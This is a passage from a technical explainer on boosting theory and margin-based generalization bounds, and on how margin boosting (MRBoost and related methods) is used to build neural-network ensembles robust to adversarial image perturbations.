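Conversely, if a vote has a margin of at least γ at every point, its average margin is at least γ under any weighting, so at least one of its rules must have an edge of at least γ. Without rule C, for instance, the condition fails, because A and B are each right exactly half the time when a and b each carry half the weight. The best vote of A and B then has a minimum margin of zero. The condition also fails if the training set contains the same input twice with opposite labels.

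With more than two classes, "better than chance" needs a new definition, since being right half the time is a demanding requirement for a base classifier when there are ten classes. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) uses a standard definition that puts weights on pairs, each made up of a training point and one wrong label for it. Under these weights, a base classifier has to give the correct label more often than the paired wrong label, by at least γ. A classifier that is right on 30% of the weight and gives the paired wrong label on 20% has an edge of 0.1, although it is usually wrong. If some base classifier has an edge of at least γ for every weighting, then, as with two classes, some weighted vote is right on the whole training set.

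### AdaBoost

The minimax theorem guarantees that a good vote exists, and boosting finds one by playing the game repeatedly. Freund and Schapire's version needs at most about 16 × ln(n) / γ² rounds for n training points. In the example, this bound is 159 rounds, though three were enough. This version also requires γ as an input, but γ is rarely known in advance.

AdaBoost, their better-known algorithm, avoids this by adjusting the size of its steps to the rule it has just found:

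1. Start with equal weights on all training points.
2. Find a rule with a small weighted error and compute its edge e.
3. Give the rule a voting weight α = ½ × ln( (1 + e) / (1 − e) ), so that better rules count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each point by e^(−α) if the rule is right there and by e^(α) if it is wrong (in these two powers e is the number 2.718…), then rescale.
5. Repeat from step 2. The final classifier is the weighted vote.

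After step 4, the points that the newly added rule classifies correctly carry exactly half the total weight, so choosing that rule again next would gain nothing. The points where the current vote has the smallest margin always carry the most weight.

On the three points, AdaBoost also picks A, B and C in turn, but their edges are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, so C gets 47% of the vote and A only 20%. After three rounds, the vote is right on every point, but the minimum margin is only 0.05. If AdaBoost keeps going, the minimum margin rises to 0.13 after four rounds and 0.21 after six, and it approaches 1/3, even though there are no training errors left to correct.

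Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, proved that AdaBoost raises margins in general:

share of training points with margin ≤ θ ≤ product over rounds of √( (1 − e)^(1−θ) × (1 + e)^(1+θ) )

Suppose θ is 0.05 and every rule has an edge of at least 0.2, so it is wrong on at most 40% of the weight. Each round then multiplies the bound by about 0.99. With 1,000 training points, the bound falls below one in a thousand after 673 rounds, so every point has a margin above 0.05. The argument works for θ up to about half the smallest edge, whereas the minimax theorem guarantees that some vote exists whose minimum margin is the full edge. In practice, the edges usually shrink as the weight collects on difficult points, and if they shrink too fast, the bound stops being useful.

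### Margins and test error

Schapire and colleagues wanted to explain why AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after it has classified every training example correctly. On a dataset of printed letters, a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. With five trees, AdaBoost made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, its test error was 3.1%, even though the usual theory predicted that a classifier this complicated, with over two million decision nodes, would overfit.

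They found that the extra trees were raising the margins. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5. After 100 rounds none did. They then proved a bound that connects margins to errors on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the following holds for every possible vote and every θ above zero:

test error ≤ share of training points with margin ≤ θ + c × √( ln n × ln |H| / (θ² × n) + ln(1/δ) / n )

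Here n is the number of training points, |H| is the number of different base classifiers available, and c is a constant. A vote does well on new data if few training points have small margins, the training set is large and the base classifiers are simple. The number of classifiers in the vote does not appear in the bound, so there is no direct penalty for using a thousand trees. Margins matter a lot, since doubling θ shrinks the main term as much as quadrupling n, ignoring the slowly growing logarithm.

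The proof replaces the full vote with a small random sample of it. If 75% of the vote is right at a point, the margin there is 0.5, and a sample of 101 classifiers has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the wrong majority. If only 55% is right, the chance is about 16%. A vote with large margins therefore behaves like a much smaller vote, and there are few enough small votes that good performance on the training data is unlikely to be luck.

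The bound is more useful for explaining the general pattern of the results than for predicting error rates. Schapire and colleagues say that it becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, even for simple base classifiers. It is useless for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so with 50,000 training pictures the square root term in the bound is at least 69, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Abernethy and colleagues leave such bounds out of their analysis because they are far too loose for deep networks, even without an attacker.

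### The arc-gv dispute

If large margins cause low test error, an algorithm that enlarges them further should do better than AdaBoost. Breiman (1999) tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* with an algorithm called arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weight:

α = ½ × ln( (1 + e) / (1 − e) ) − ½ × ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

where ρ is the minimum margin of the vote so far. A new rule gets no votes once its edge is down to ρ, which happens only when the minimum margin is already as large as it can be. Breiman proved that arc-gv approaches this maximum if it always picks the rule with the largest edge, which AdaBoost does not guarantee. In his experiments arc-gv had larger margins across the board, but did worse on test data in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

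Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. Breiman had tried to keep the base classifiers equally complex by giving every tree 16 leaves, but such trees can still differ in depth, and Reyzin and Schapire noticed that arc-gv's were deeper. A deeper tree applies more tests before classifying a point, so it can single out a few training points more easily. The table gives their averages after 500 rounds, with AdaBoost's figure first and arc-gv's second.

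| Dataset | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

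This fits the bound of Schapire and colleagues, in which more complex base classifiers can cancel the benefit of larger margins. The explanation is less convincing for the digits 1 and 7, where the trees were almost the same depth but arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire switched to stumps, which all have one question and two leaves. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but AdaBoost's average margin was much higher on all five, at 0.20 to 0.36 compared with 0.05 to 0.14. AdaBoost also had the lower test error on four of them, though sometimes only slightly. Raising the margins of the worst points seems to have lowered arc-gv's margins on nearly all the others. Reyzin and Schapire never found a type of base classifier of fixed complexity for which arc-gv had the better margins overall,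 which would have allowed the cleanest test of the theory.

Breiman had a theoretical argument too. For votes in which every training point has a margin of at least θ, he proved a bound without the square root, which is much smaller when the data are plentiful. This seemed to make the minimum margin the quantity that matters. Later bounds removed that advantage. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) proved one that is always sharper than Breiman's and doesn't depend on the minimum margin alone. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, did the same using only the quantities in the 1998 bound. Leaving out constants and δ, theirs is:

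test error ≤ s + √( s × K ) + K, where K = ln n × ln |H| / (θ² × n)

and s is the share of training points with a margin of at most θ. Suppose there are 100,000 training points and a million base classifiers, and 99% of the points have margins above 0.5 but the worst has a margin of only 0.1. A bound that uses the minimum margin has to set θ just below 0.1, which gives K = 16%. With θ = 0.5, K is 0.6%, and the whole bound comes to 2.4% even after counting the 1% of points that fall short. A few outliers can ruin the minimum margin, as *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) also points out, without doing much harm to the classifier.

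*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) has since closed the remaining gap by replacing the ln n under the square root with a smaller term that depends on s. Except in extreme cases, no bound based only on the margins, the amount of data and the number of base classifiers can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

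But those quantities don't fully explain test error. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) compares AdaBoost with LightGBM, a modern boosting program, on forest-cover data. LightGBM had far smaller margins but a slightly lower test error. Its trees can output any number between −1 and 1, and most of their outputs are close to zero. If 100 trees have equal votes, and one is right about a point with full confidence while the other 99 output zero, the margin is only 1/100, even though no tree favours the wrong answer. The paper proves a refined bound that takes the size of the outputs into account and ranks the two programs correctly.

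Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) proved in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own sample, has the lowest expected error that any boosting method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. The expected error of a single AdaBoost classifier can be higher by a logarithmic factor.

The margin explanation still holds in a weaker form. Large margins on most training points, from simple base classifiers, imply a low test error, but raising the smallest margin does not necessarily lower that error. Zhang and colleagues justify their ensemble defence by the tendency of large-margin classifiers to do well on new data, but they maximise a minimum margin, as Breiman did. Whether doing so helps on new pictures therefore needs to be tested.

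### Votes and distances

Besides the vote margin, "margin" can also mean the input-space margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. An attacker can move an input only a limited distance, so the input-space margin determines whether an attack succeeds.

The vote margin can be very different from the distance an attacker has to move the input to change the majority vote. Suppose the input is a single number, the correct label at 0.01 is "+", and three rules answer "+" above 0, above 0.002 and above 0.004. All three are right at 0.01, so the vote margin is 1, the largest possible, but an attacker only has to move the input by 0.008 to make two of them answer "−". If instead one rule answers "+" above −5, one answers "+" above −6 and one always answers "−", the vote margin at 0.01 is only 1/3, but the attacker has to move the input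 by more than 5.

A link between the two does exist when the ensemble averages scores that change smoothly. Let the score margin m be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, and let L be the largest Lipschitz constant (fastest rate of change) of any class's score. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the correct score falls by at most L × r and any wrong score rises by at most L × r. The gap shrinks by at most 2 × L × r, so the label cannot change as long as

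r < m / (2L)

The input-space margin is therefore at least m/(2L), measured in the same kind of distance as L. In the earlier example, a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of average size 0.01, L is about 31 under an l-infinity limit. If every class has a score like this, a score margin of 1 protects a radius of about 0.016, or 4/255, half the usual limit of 8/255.

A larger score margin helps only if L doesn't grow with it. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both m and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Averaging is safe because if each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so does their average. Some proofs of robustness use this calculation, and the difficulty is keeping L small.

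A hard vote has no such L, because a class's share of the vote jumps whenever a member changes its answer. Even a large vote margin at a training point therefore guarantees nothing about a point 0.001 away. AdaBoost measures margins only at the training points, so it can raise them all close to 1 and still leave the ensemble easy to attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the minimum margin with the robust margin, which is the smallest margin over all training points and all perturbations the attacker may make.

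## How does margin boosting account for an attacker?

Margin boosting accounts for an attacker by treating every perturbed version of every training picture as a training example in its own right. Zhang and colleagues look for the vote with the largest robust margin:

robust margin = min over (x, y) in S and δ in B of [ share of votes for y − largest share for a wrong class, both at x + δ ]

S is the training set and B is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. A robust margin of 0.2 means that the correct class leads by at least 20 points for every picture in S under every perturbation in B. If the robust margin is positive, no perturbation in B can make the ensemble misclassify a training picture. Ordinary boosting is the special case in which B contains only "no change".

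### The attacker's options

The search for this vote is a game. The attacker picks an entry, which consists of a training picture x, its correct label y, a wrong label y′ and a perturbation δ. A base classifier scores 1 on the entry if it labels x + δ correctly, −1 if it gives the wrong label y′, and 0 if it gives some other label. The learner picks a vote, and its score is the weighted average of its members' scores:

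max over votes of ( min over entries of [ share for y at x + δ − share for y′ at x + δ ] )

Because the entry includes a wrong label, the attacker can name the strongest rival class. The minimum is therefore exactly the robust margin.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, each with nine possible wrong labels. With a limit of 8/255, each of a picture's 3,072 pixel values can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 options per value. The attacker can therefore choose from a list of about 450,000 × 17^3,072 entries, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

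### MRBoost, round by round

MRBoost runs this game in rounds. The attacker's side keeps a weight on every entry, and the learner's side adds one base classifier per round. A classifier's edge is its average score under the current weights.

1. Give every entry the same weight.
2. Add the base classifier with the largest edge. Game theorists call this a best response, since the learner sees the weights before choosing.
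3. Multiply an entry's weight by e^(−η) if the new classifier labels it correctly and by e^η if the classifier gives the listed wrong label. Leave the weight alone if the classifier gives some other label. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The number η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then give each of the T chosen classifiers one vote.

In a small example, the training set is one picture of a cat, the attacker has two perturbations, and there are four networks:

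| Network | Answer under perturbation 1 | Answer under perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | cat | dog |
| B | frog | cat |
| C | cat | frog |
| D | dog | cat |

The attacker can fool any of these networks. There are four entries because each of the two perturbations can be paired with either wrong label, dog or frog. With η = 0.69, an entry's weight halves when the new network is right and doubles when the network gives that entry's wrong label.

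| Round | Weights on dog/1, frog/1, dog/2, frog/2 | Network added | Vote margin under perturbations 1 and 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | A | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 1/8, 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 | B | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 | C | 1/3, 0 |
| 4 | 1/11, 2/11, 4/11, 4/11 | D | 1/4, 1/4 |

All four networks tie in the first round, so the choice of A is arbitrary. B and D tie in the second round, and C and D in the third. A answers "dog" under the second perturbation, so the entry for dog under that perturbation gets half of the total weight, and the next network has to classify it correctly. After four rounds, "cat" has two of the four votes under either perturbation, while "dog" and "frog" have one each, so the robust margin is 1/4.

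No other vote of these networks has a smallest margin above 1/4. When all four entries have equal weight, each network is right on two of them and gives the listed wrong label on one, so its edge is 1/4. The margins of any vote therefore also average 1/4 over the four entries, and the smallest margin can't be higher than the average.

MRBoost spreads the weight over many perturbations, whereas adversarial training uses only the worst one it can find. Zhang and colleagues show that the weights in each round are the ones that maximise

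total loss of the classifiers chosen so far − (distance from equal weights) / η

Here a classifier's loss is the negative of its score, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Without the second term, all the weight would go to the entries that fool the current vote most. The second term keeps some weight on every entry, and the convergence proof depends on it.

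If the attacker can't change the picture at all, MRBoost becomes AdaBoost with a different choice of step size.

### When does a perfect vote exist?

Zhang and colleagues prove that a vote with the largest robust margin is right on every training picture under every allowed perturbation exactly when the following condition holds for some fixed τ above zero:

for every weighting of the entries, some base classifier has an edge of at least τ

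With two classes, this means being right on at least (1 + τ)/2 of the weight. It is the weak learning condition from ordinary boosting, applied to perturbed pictures. In the example with four networks, τ is 1/4.

The proof has two steps. First, a perfect vote exists exactly when the largest possible robust margin is positive. Second, as in ordinary boosting, a minimax theorem makes the order of moves irrelevant:

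min over weightings of ( max over base classifiers of the edge ) = max over votes of ( robust margin )

The condition therefore holds exactly when some vote has a robust margin of at least τ.

The second step needs more care than the paper gives it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games, but here there can be infinitely many perturbations and infinitely many networks. Zhang and colleagues assume that both sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their own edges) and apply a minimax theorem for infinite games. Compactness alone isn't enough, because a vote jumps when a network changes its answer, and in some games with such jumps the order of moves matters even when both sides randomise. Counting a tie as a mistake repairs the proof for networks whose scores change continuously with the pixels and the weights. The problem also disappears for digital pictures, because their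 pixels take only 256 values, which makes the game finite in effect.

### What "optimal" means

Zhang and colleagues call margin boosting optimal because no other boosting method can guarantee a perfect vote under a milder condition. If another method guarantees a perfect vote whenever the base classifiers meet some condition C, then C implies that a perfect vote exists. That implies the weak learning condition above, so C can't be milder than that condition. *A theory of multiclass boosting* (2011) worked out the weakest conditions for boosting with several classes and no attacker, and the new theorem extends that work to perturbed inputs.

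The result is narrower than the word "optimal" suggests. The weak learning condition is equivalent to the existence of a perfect vote, as Zhang and colleagues note in their conference slides. This equivalence doesn't establish whether a particular network design meets the condition, and checking directly would mean finding a good network for every possible weighting.

The comparison also covers only methods that return a weighted vote. For example, if there are two classes and the only base classifier is always wrong, every weighted vote is wrong too, but a method that reverses the classifier's answers is always right.

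When no perfect vote exists, the theorem guarantees nothing, and maximising the robust margin can be a poor goal. For example, a training set might contain the same picture twice, labelled "cat" once and "dog" once. Any lead for "cat" is a deficit on the copy labelled "dog", so no vote can have a robust margin above zero. If one base classifier always answers "cat" and another always answers "dog", an equal vote of the two has a margin of zero on every picture. This vote maximises the robust margin although it is no better than a coin toss, and even a vote that got every other training picture right could not have a higher robust margin.

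Most importantly, the theorem covers only the training set. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how little a perfect training result can mean. The inputs form a vast number of pairs, each with a "+" point and a "−" point, and an attacker can reach the midpoint between them from either one. The data include only one point from each pair, and the midpoint's correct label is the label of that point. Every base classifier labels the "+" and "−" points correctly, and for every possible labelling of the midpoints there is a base classifier that uses it.

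For any training set, some base classifier gets all the relevant midpoints right, so the weak learning condition holds. The vote with the largest robust margin then classifies the whole training set correctly under attack. But the training data contain no information about the midpoints of other pairs. If the labels of those midpoints are random, any method averages 50% accuracy under attack on the new pairs, even though its clean accuracy is 100%.

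Zhang and colleagues argue that a milder condition indirectly helps on new data because it allows simpler base classifiers, which are less likely to overfit. The argument is reasonable, but they don't prove that a larger robust margin lowers the error on new pictures.

### A stricter condition

The greedy robust boosting of Abernethy and colleagues rests on a condition that looks similar. It puts weights on training pictures paired with wrong labels, but not on perturbations. For every such weighting, some base classifier must satisfy

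share of weight where it is right under every perturbation − share where some perturbation produces the listed wrong label ≥ γ

With two classes, this means that some network must have a weighted robust accuracy above 50% under every weighting of the training pictures.

This stricter condition implies the one for margin boosting. Given any weighting of MRBoost's entries, we can add together the weights of entries that differ only in their perturbation. Under the summed weights, the stricter condition guarantees a classifier with an edge of at least γ. At any single perturbation, this classifier is right wherever it is right under all perturbations, and it gives the listed wrong label only where some perturbation makes it do so. Its edge on the original entries is therefore also at least γ.

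The reverse doesn't hold. In the example with four networks, none is right under both perturbations, so each has an edge of zero or less by the stricter definition, yet their vote is perfect. Zhang and colleagues prove the same point using the rules that each fail on one short interval. The stricter condition fails if the attacker can fool every available network on even one training picture, choosing a separate perturbation for each. Margin boosting can still succeed in that case if different networks require different perturbations to fool them.

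In practice, Abernethy and colleagues also use an even stricter condition, which counts any wrong answer as a failure. It requires only one search for a perturbation per picture, while the first condition requires one for each wrong label, or nine per picture on CIFAR-10. Suppose a network withstands every attack on 40% of the weight, and some perturbation produces the listed wrong label on 20%. Its edge is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 under the first condition but 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under the second.

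The stricter condition allows the attacker's list to be much shorter. Abernethy and colleagues reduce their problem to ordinary boosting on 450,000 pairs of a picture and a wrong label, so the theory requires far fewer rounds.

### How many rounds does the theory require?

The proof that MRBoost converges compares the two sides. Let v be the largest possible robust margin.

- The learner responds to the weights in each round, so the edge of the classifier it adds is always at least v.
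- Exponential weights guarantee that the attacker, averaged over all rounds, does almost as well as if it had known the best single entry in advance. The shortfall per round is called the average regret.

The final vote's robust margin is its score on that best single entry, which is at least the average edge minus the average regret. The average edge is at least v, so the robust margin is at least v minus the average regret.

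For a finite list of N entries, the size of the regret is well known. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024), which studies exponential weights against an opponent much like MRBoost's learner, gives the standard bound for losses between 0 and 1. MRBoost's losses run from −1 to 1, which doubles it:

v − robust margin after T rounds ≤ √( 2 × ln N / T )

For CIFAR-10, ln N is 3,072 × ln 17 + ln 450,000, or about 8,717.

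| Rounds | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59 |
| 4,358 | 2 |
| 17,433 | 1 |
| 1.74 million | 0.1 |

Margins lie between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2, and the bound is uninformative until about round 4,400. It falls to 1, the largest possible margin, after roughly 17,400 rounds. Before then it cannot guarantee a vote without mistakes, and even then it could do so only if a vote with nearly the maximum margin existed. If the best possible robust margin were 0.2, the guarantee would take about 436,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues use five rounds in their experiments.

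The same calculation for the 450,000 pairs of Abernethy and colleagues gives a gap of 1 after about 26 rounds. Their guarantee takes fewer rounds, but it compares the vote with the best result in their own stricter game, and that result may be much worse than v.

The bound also assumes a step size chosen to suit the length of the list. The paper's theorem allows any η up to 1/(2√T), which is far smaller. At that maximum, the standard analysis needs about 300 million rounds to bring the gap down to 1. Even smaller steps can prevent convergence altogether, because the weights hardly move as η approaches zero and MRBoost can pick the same network every time.

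Another assumption is that the learner always finds the best network for the current weights. If training falls short of the best edge by up to 0.1 in each round, the final gap can be 0.1 larger, however many rounds there are.

Five rounds may still be enough despite these numbers, because the bound covers the worst possible game, and the four-network example reached the best possible vote in four rounds. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a tighter analysis of exponential weights matches a known lower bound, so there is little room to improve the formula for arbitrary losses. But real games may be easier, since two perturbations that get the same answers from every network count as one. Montasser and colleagues used this fact to reduce an infinite set of perturbations to a finite one. If the perturbations fell into only 1,000 such groups for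 each picture and wrong label, about 40 rounds would bring the bound down to 1. Experiments have to establish whether anything like this holds for neural networks and whether a five-network ensemble succeeds.

### When the worst perturbations have no volume

Zhang and colleagues state their bound for a continuous perturbation set, where counting entries is impossible. They replace the count with a volume:

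v − robust margin after T rounds ≤ 3 × |ln( n × K × volume of B )| / √T

where n is the number of training pictures and K the number of classes.

This bound can't be right as it stands, because it depends on the volume of B, which changes with the unit of measurement. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value can vary within a range of 16/255, so B has a volume of (16/255)^3,072 and the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 25,000/√T. If 16/255 of the scale counts as one unit instead, the volume is 1 and the bound drops to about 39/√T, even though the pictures, the networks and the attacker's options are the same.

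A simple case shows the theorem failing outright. The only training input is 0, its correct label is "+", and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. There are three rules:

- Rule A answers "−" only at the exact point 0.5.
- Rule B answers "−" only from −0.5 to −0.4.
- Rule C answers "−" only from 0.2 to 0.3.

No two rules are wrong at once, so an equal vote has a robust margin of 1/3. But MRBoost starts with weights spread evenly over the whole range, so the single point 0.5, where rule A is wrong, has no weight. Rule A therefore appears perfect, and MRBoost picks it. The weights then shrink by the same factor everywhere except at 0.5, and rescaling makes them even again, so MRBoost picks A in every round. It ends up with A alone, whose robust margin is −1. The gap is at least 4/3 after any number of rounds, although by the theorem it should shrink towards zero.

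The guarantee for exponential weights on a continuum depends on how concentrated the best attack is. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) gives a bound for one class of losses that contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attack used for comparison and the starting weights. This divergence is infinite for an attack that always uses one exact point.

Krichene (2015), in *Dual Averaging on Compactly-Supported Distributions And Application to No-Regret Learning*, notes that infinite sets require extra assumptions. It is enough that the loss changes at a limited rate from point to point and that every point of the set lies in a convex part of it with at least some fixed volume. A ball of perturbations meets the second condition, but right-or-wrong votes violate the first because they jump between two values. An ensemble that used smooth scores could meet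 both. Even then, with 3,072 pixel values and losses of at most 1, Krichene's bound for exponential weights takes about 68,000 rounds to fall to 1.

Ordinary neural networks avoid the extreme case of rule A. Their scores change continuously, so if a perturbation makes a wrong class score strictly higher than the correct one, all sufficiently similar perturbations do too. The perturbations that fool a network then have some volume, but it can be tiny. Suppose they fill a box half as wide as the perturbation set in each of the 3,072 directions. The box contains 1 part in 2^3,072 of the total volume, and the standard analysis needs about 4,300 rounds to bring the bound for it down to 1. A narrower box needs more rounds. Continuous MRBoost can therefore guarantee protection only against fooling regions above a certain size, and that size shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

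### Boosting networks that are barely robust

Blum and colleagues give another theoretical result, with guarantees for new data. They show that a training method that produces networks robust on only a small share β of the data, such as 10%, can be used to build a predictor that is robust on nearly all of it. They assume that a perfectly robust predictor exists. They also require the networks to be accurate on unaltered inputs, and to be robust on the β share to perturbations of twice the intended size, such as 16/255 for a limit of 8/255.

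Their algorithm, β-RoBoost, builds a cascade instead of a vote:

1. Train a network to resist perturbations of twice the limit.
2. Keep only the training examples on which the network isn't robust at that distance.
3. Train the next network on those, and repeat.
4. To classify a new input, ask the first network. If it gives the same label to every point within the limit around the input, return that label. Otherwise, ask the next network.

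If the first network is robust to twice the limit on a picture, it still answers consistently after an attack, because the attacker moves the picture by at most the limit and the check covers points at most that much further away. On other pictures the network may abstain. If it does answer, its label matches the one it gives the unaltered picture, which is among the points checked. A confident answer is therefore wrong only when the network mislabels the unaltered picture.

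A cascade can withstand an attacker even when no weighted vote of the same rules can. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 10, both with the correct label "+", and the attacker may move either by at most 1. Rule A answers "−" only between 10.4 and 10.6, and rule B only between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can fool A near 10 and B near 0, so no weighted vote of the two has a positive robust margin. The cascade uses A's answer unless A gives conflicting labels within a distance of 1 of the input it receives, in which case it passes the input to B. If the input starts at 0, A always answers "+". If it starts at 10, either A answers "+" or the input goes to B, which answers "+", so the cascade is right in both cases. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because a cascade isn't a vote.

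Each round removes at least a share β of the examples that remain, so a share of at most (1 − β)^T is left after T rounds. To bring the error under attack down to ε, the algorithm needs

T = ln(2/ε) / β

networks, each with a clean error of at most β × ε / 2. In a test by Abernethy and colleagues, a single adversarially trained network kept 28.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a limit of 16/255. If every round achieved a β of 28.9%, then 11 networks would be enough for an error of 10% under attack, but each could make mistakes on only 1.4% of unaltered pictures. Combining the cascade with a second layer of ordinary boosting relaxes this to β/6, or 4.8%.

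Each later network has to meet these requirements on the pictures that defeated all the earlier networks. Blum and colleagues call this progress crucial and leave it to future experiments. The check in step 4 is also an obstacle because it requires proving, for every input the system receives, that a network's label is constant throughout a region.

The doubled distance is necessary when β is 1/2 or less. In the example with pairs and midpoints, a learner that guesses the midpoint labels at random is robust on half the data on average. No boosting method can learn the midpoint labels from such guesses. If β is above 1/2 for every distribution of the data, robustness at the original distance is enough, and ordinary boosting works. Blum and colleagues also prove that any method that learns to be robust on nearly all the data can be converted into a barely robust one at twice the distance, so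 their requirement is no stronger than the goal.

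## How is a margin-boosted ensemble of neural networks trained?

Zhang and colleagues train a margin-boosted ensemble one network at a time, on images altered to fool the new network and the earlier ones together. Their practical algorithm, MRBoost.NN, keeps the outline of MRBoost but replaces nearly every step, because the exact version is computationally infeasible for neural networks.

In each round, MRBoost adds the network with the largest edge, then reweights every entry in the attacker's list. The first step is hard because the edge is computed by counting right and wrong answers. A tiny change to a network's weights usually changes no answers, so the edge has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and ordinary training, which relies on the gradient, cannot increase it. The second step is impossible because the list is far too long to work through.

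The conference version drops the preprint's volume-based bound and proves convergence only for a finite set of perturbations. It handles a continuous set by laying a fine grid over it, but Zhang and colleagues say that nobody could run the algorithm on such a grid in practice.

| Exact MRBoost | MRBoost.NN |
|---|---|
| Counts right and wrong answers | Uses a smooth loss computed from the logits |
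| Finds the best possible network for the current weights | Trains a network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) |
| Weights every picture, wrong label and perturbation | Draws pictures with equal probability and searches for one damaging perturbation of each |
| Takes the weights from earlier networks' mistakes | Attacks the earlier networks and the new one together |
| Gives each network one vote | Averages the networks' logits |

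### Greedy robust boosting

Abernethy and colleagues had already published a practical way to boost networks under attack, and MRBoost.NN resembles it closely. Their ensemble adds up its members' logits, each multiplied by a voting weight. At each stage they keep the earlier networks fixed and choose the new network's weights w and its voting weight β to solve:

min over β and w of the average over training pictures of [ max over δ in B of CE( F(x + δ) + β × f(x + δ), y ) ]

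F is the weighted sum of the earlier networks' logits, f is the new network and CE is the cross-entropy loss. A seven-step PGD attack approximates the maximum. The method is greedy because each stage adds the best network it can without changing the earlier ones.

Training the new network on the whole ensemble's loss focuses it on the pictures the ensemble handles badly, much as in ordinary boosting, but without explicit example weights. With two classes, a picture's influence on training is 1 / (1 + e^lead), where the lead is the ensemble's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. A picture with a lead of 4 has an influence of 0.018, while one with a lead of −1 has an influence of 0.73, about 40 times as much.

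Computing F(x + δ) takes the most computation, because PGD changes δ at every step and every earlier network then has to process the picture again. Abernethy and colleagues replace F(x + δ) with F(x), the earlier networks' scores on the unaltered picture. They can compute these scores once and store them, so the earlier networks no longer need to be in memory. The stored scores take up only ten numbers per picture, or 500,000 for CIFAR-10.

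The approximation assumes that attacks don't affect the earlier networks. Suppose there are two classes, and the earlier networks score "cat" 3 higher than "dog" on the unaltered picture but 1 lower under the worst perturbation. The new network scores "cat" 1 higher under that perturbation, and β is 1. The approximation gives "cat" a lead of 3 + 1 = 4 and a loss of 0.02, so the picture has little effect on training. The true lead is −1 + 1 = 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. With two classes, the stored scores also only add a constant to the lead that PGD tries to reduce, so PGD attacks the new network alone and the method can't identify which perturbations fool the earlier networks.

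Two further choices keep the networks from being near copies of one another. Each new network starts from the previous one's weights, but with a high learning rate (the size of each update), which pushes it into a different region of possible weights. The rate then falls smoothly to zero over the stage:

learning rate = ½ × maximum rate × (1 + cos(π × share of the stage completed))

Each stage also lasts twice as long as the one before. On CIFAR-10 the first stage takes 10 epochs, so five stages take 310 epochs (10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160).

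The pseudocode in the paper's appendix sets both β and the new network's weights to zero at the start of each stage, which contradicts the main text. With those starting values, neither would ever change, because the gradient for the weights is proportional to β, and the gradient for β is proportional to the network's output, which is zero when its weights are zero. The main text's description is almost certainly the right one.

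### One round of MRBoost.NN

Zhang and colleagues build their main ensemble from five ResNet-18 networks, each with about 11 million parameters. A round goes as follows:

1. Copy the previous network's weights into the new network. (The first network starts from random weights.)
2. Draw 128 training pictures, all equally likely.
3. Run ten steps of PGD on each picture, using the summed logits of all the networks, including the new one.
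4. Compute the new network's own loss on the perturbed pictures, and update only that network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 epochs, then freeze the network and start the next round.

The finished ensemble averages the five networks' logits with equal weights.

In step 3, exact MRBoost would use only the earlier networks. Zhang and colleagues found that including the new network made training more stable and faster to converge. Pinot and colleagues left it out, training the second network of their defence only on attacks against the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this leaves the second network with no robustness of its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE algorithm also starts each new network from the previous one and includes the new network in the attack.

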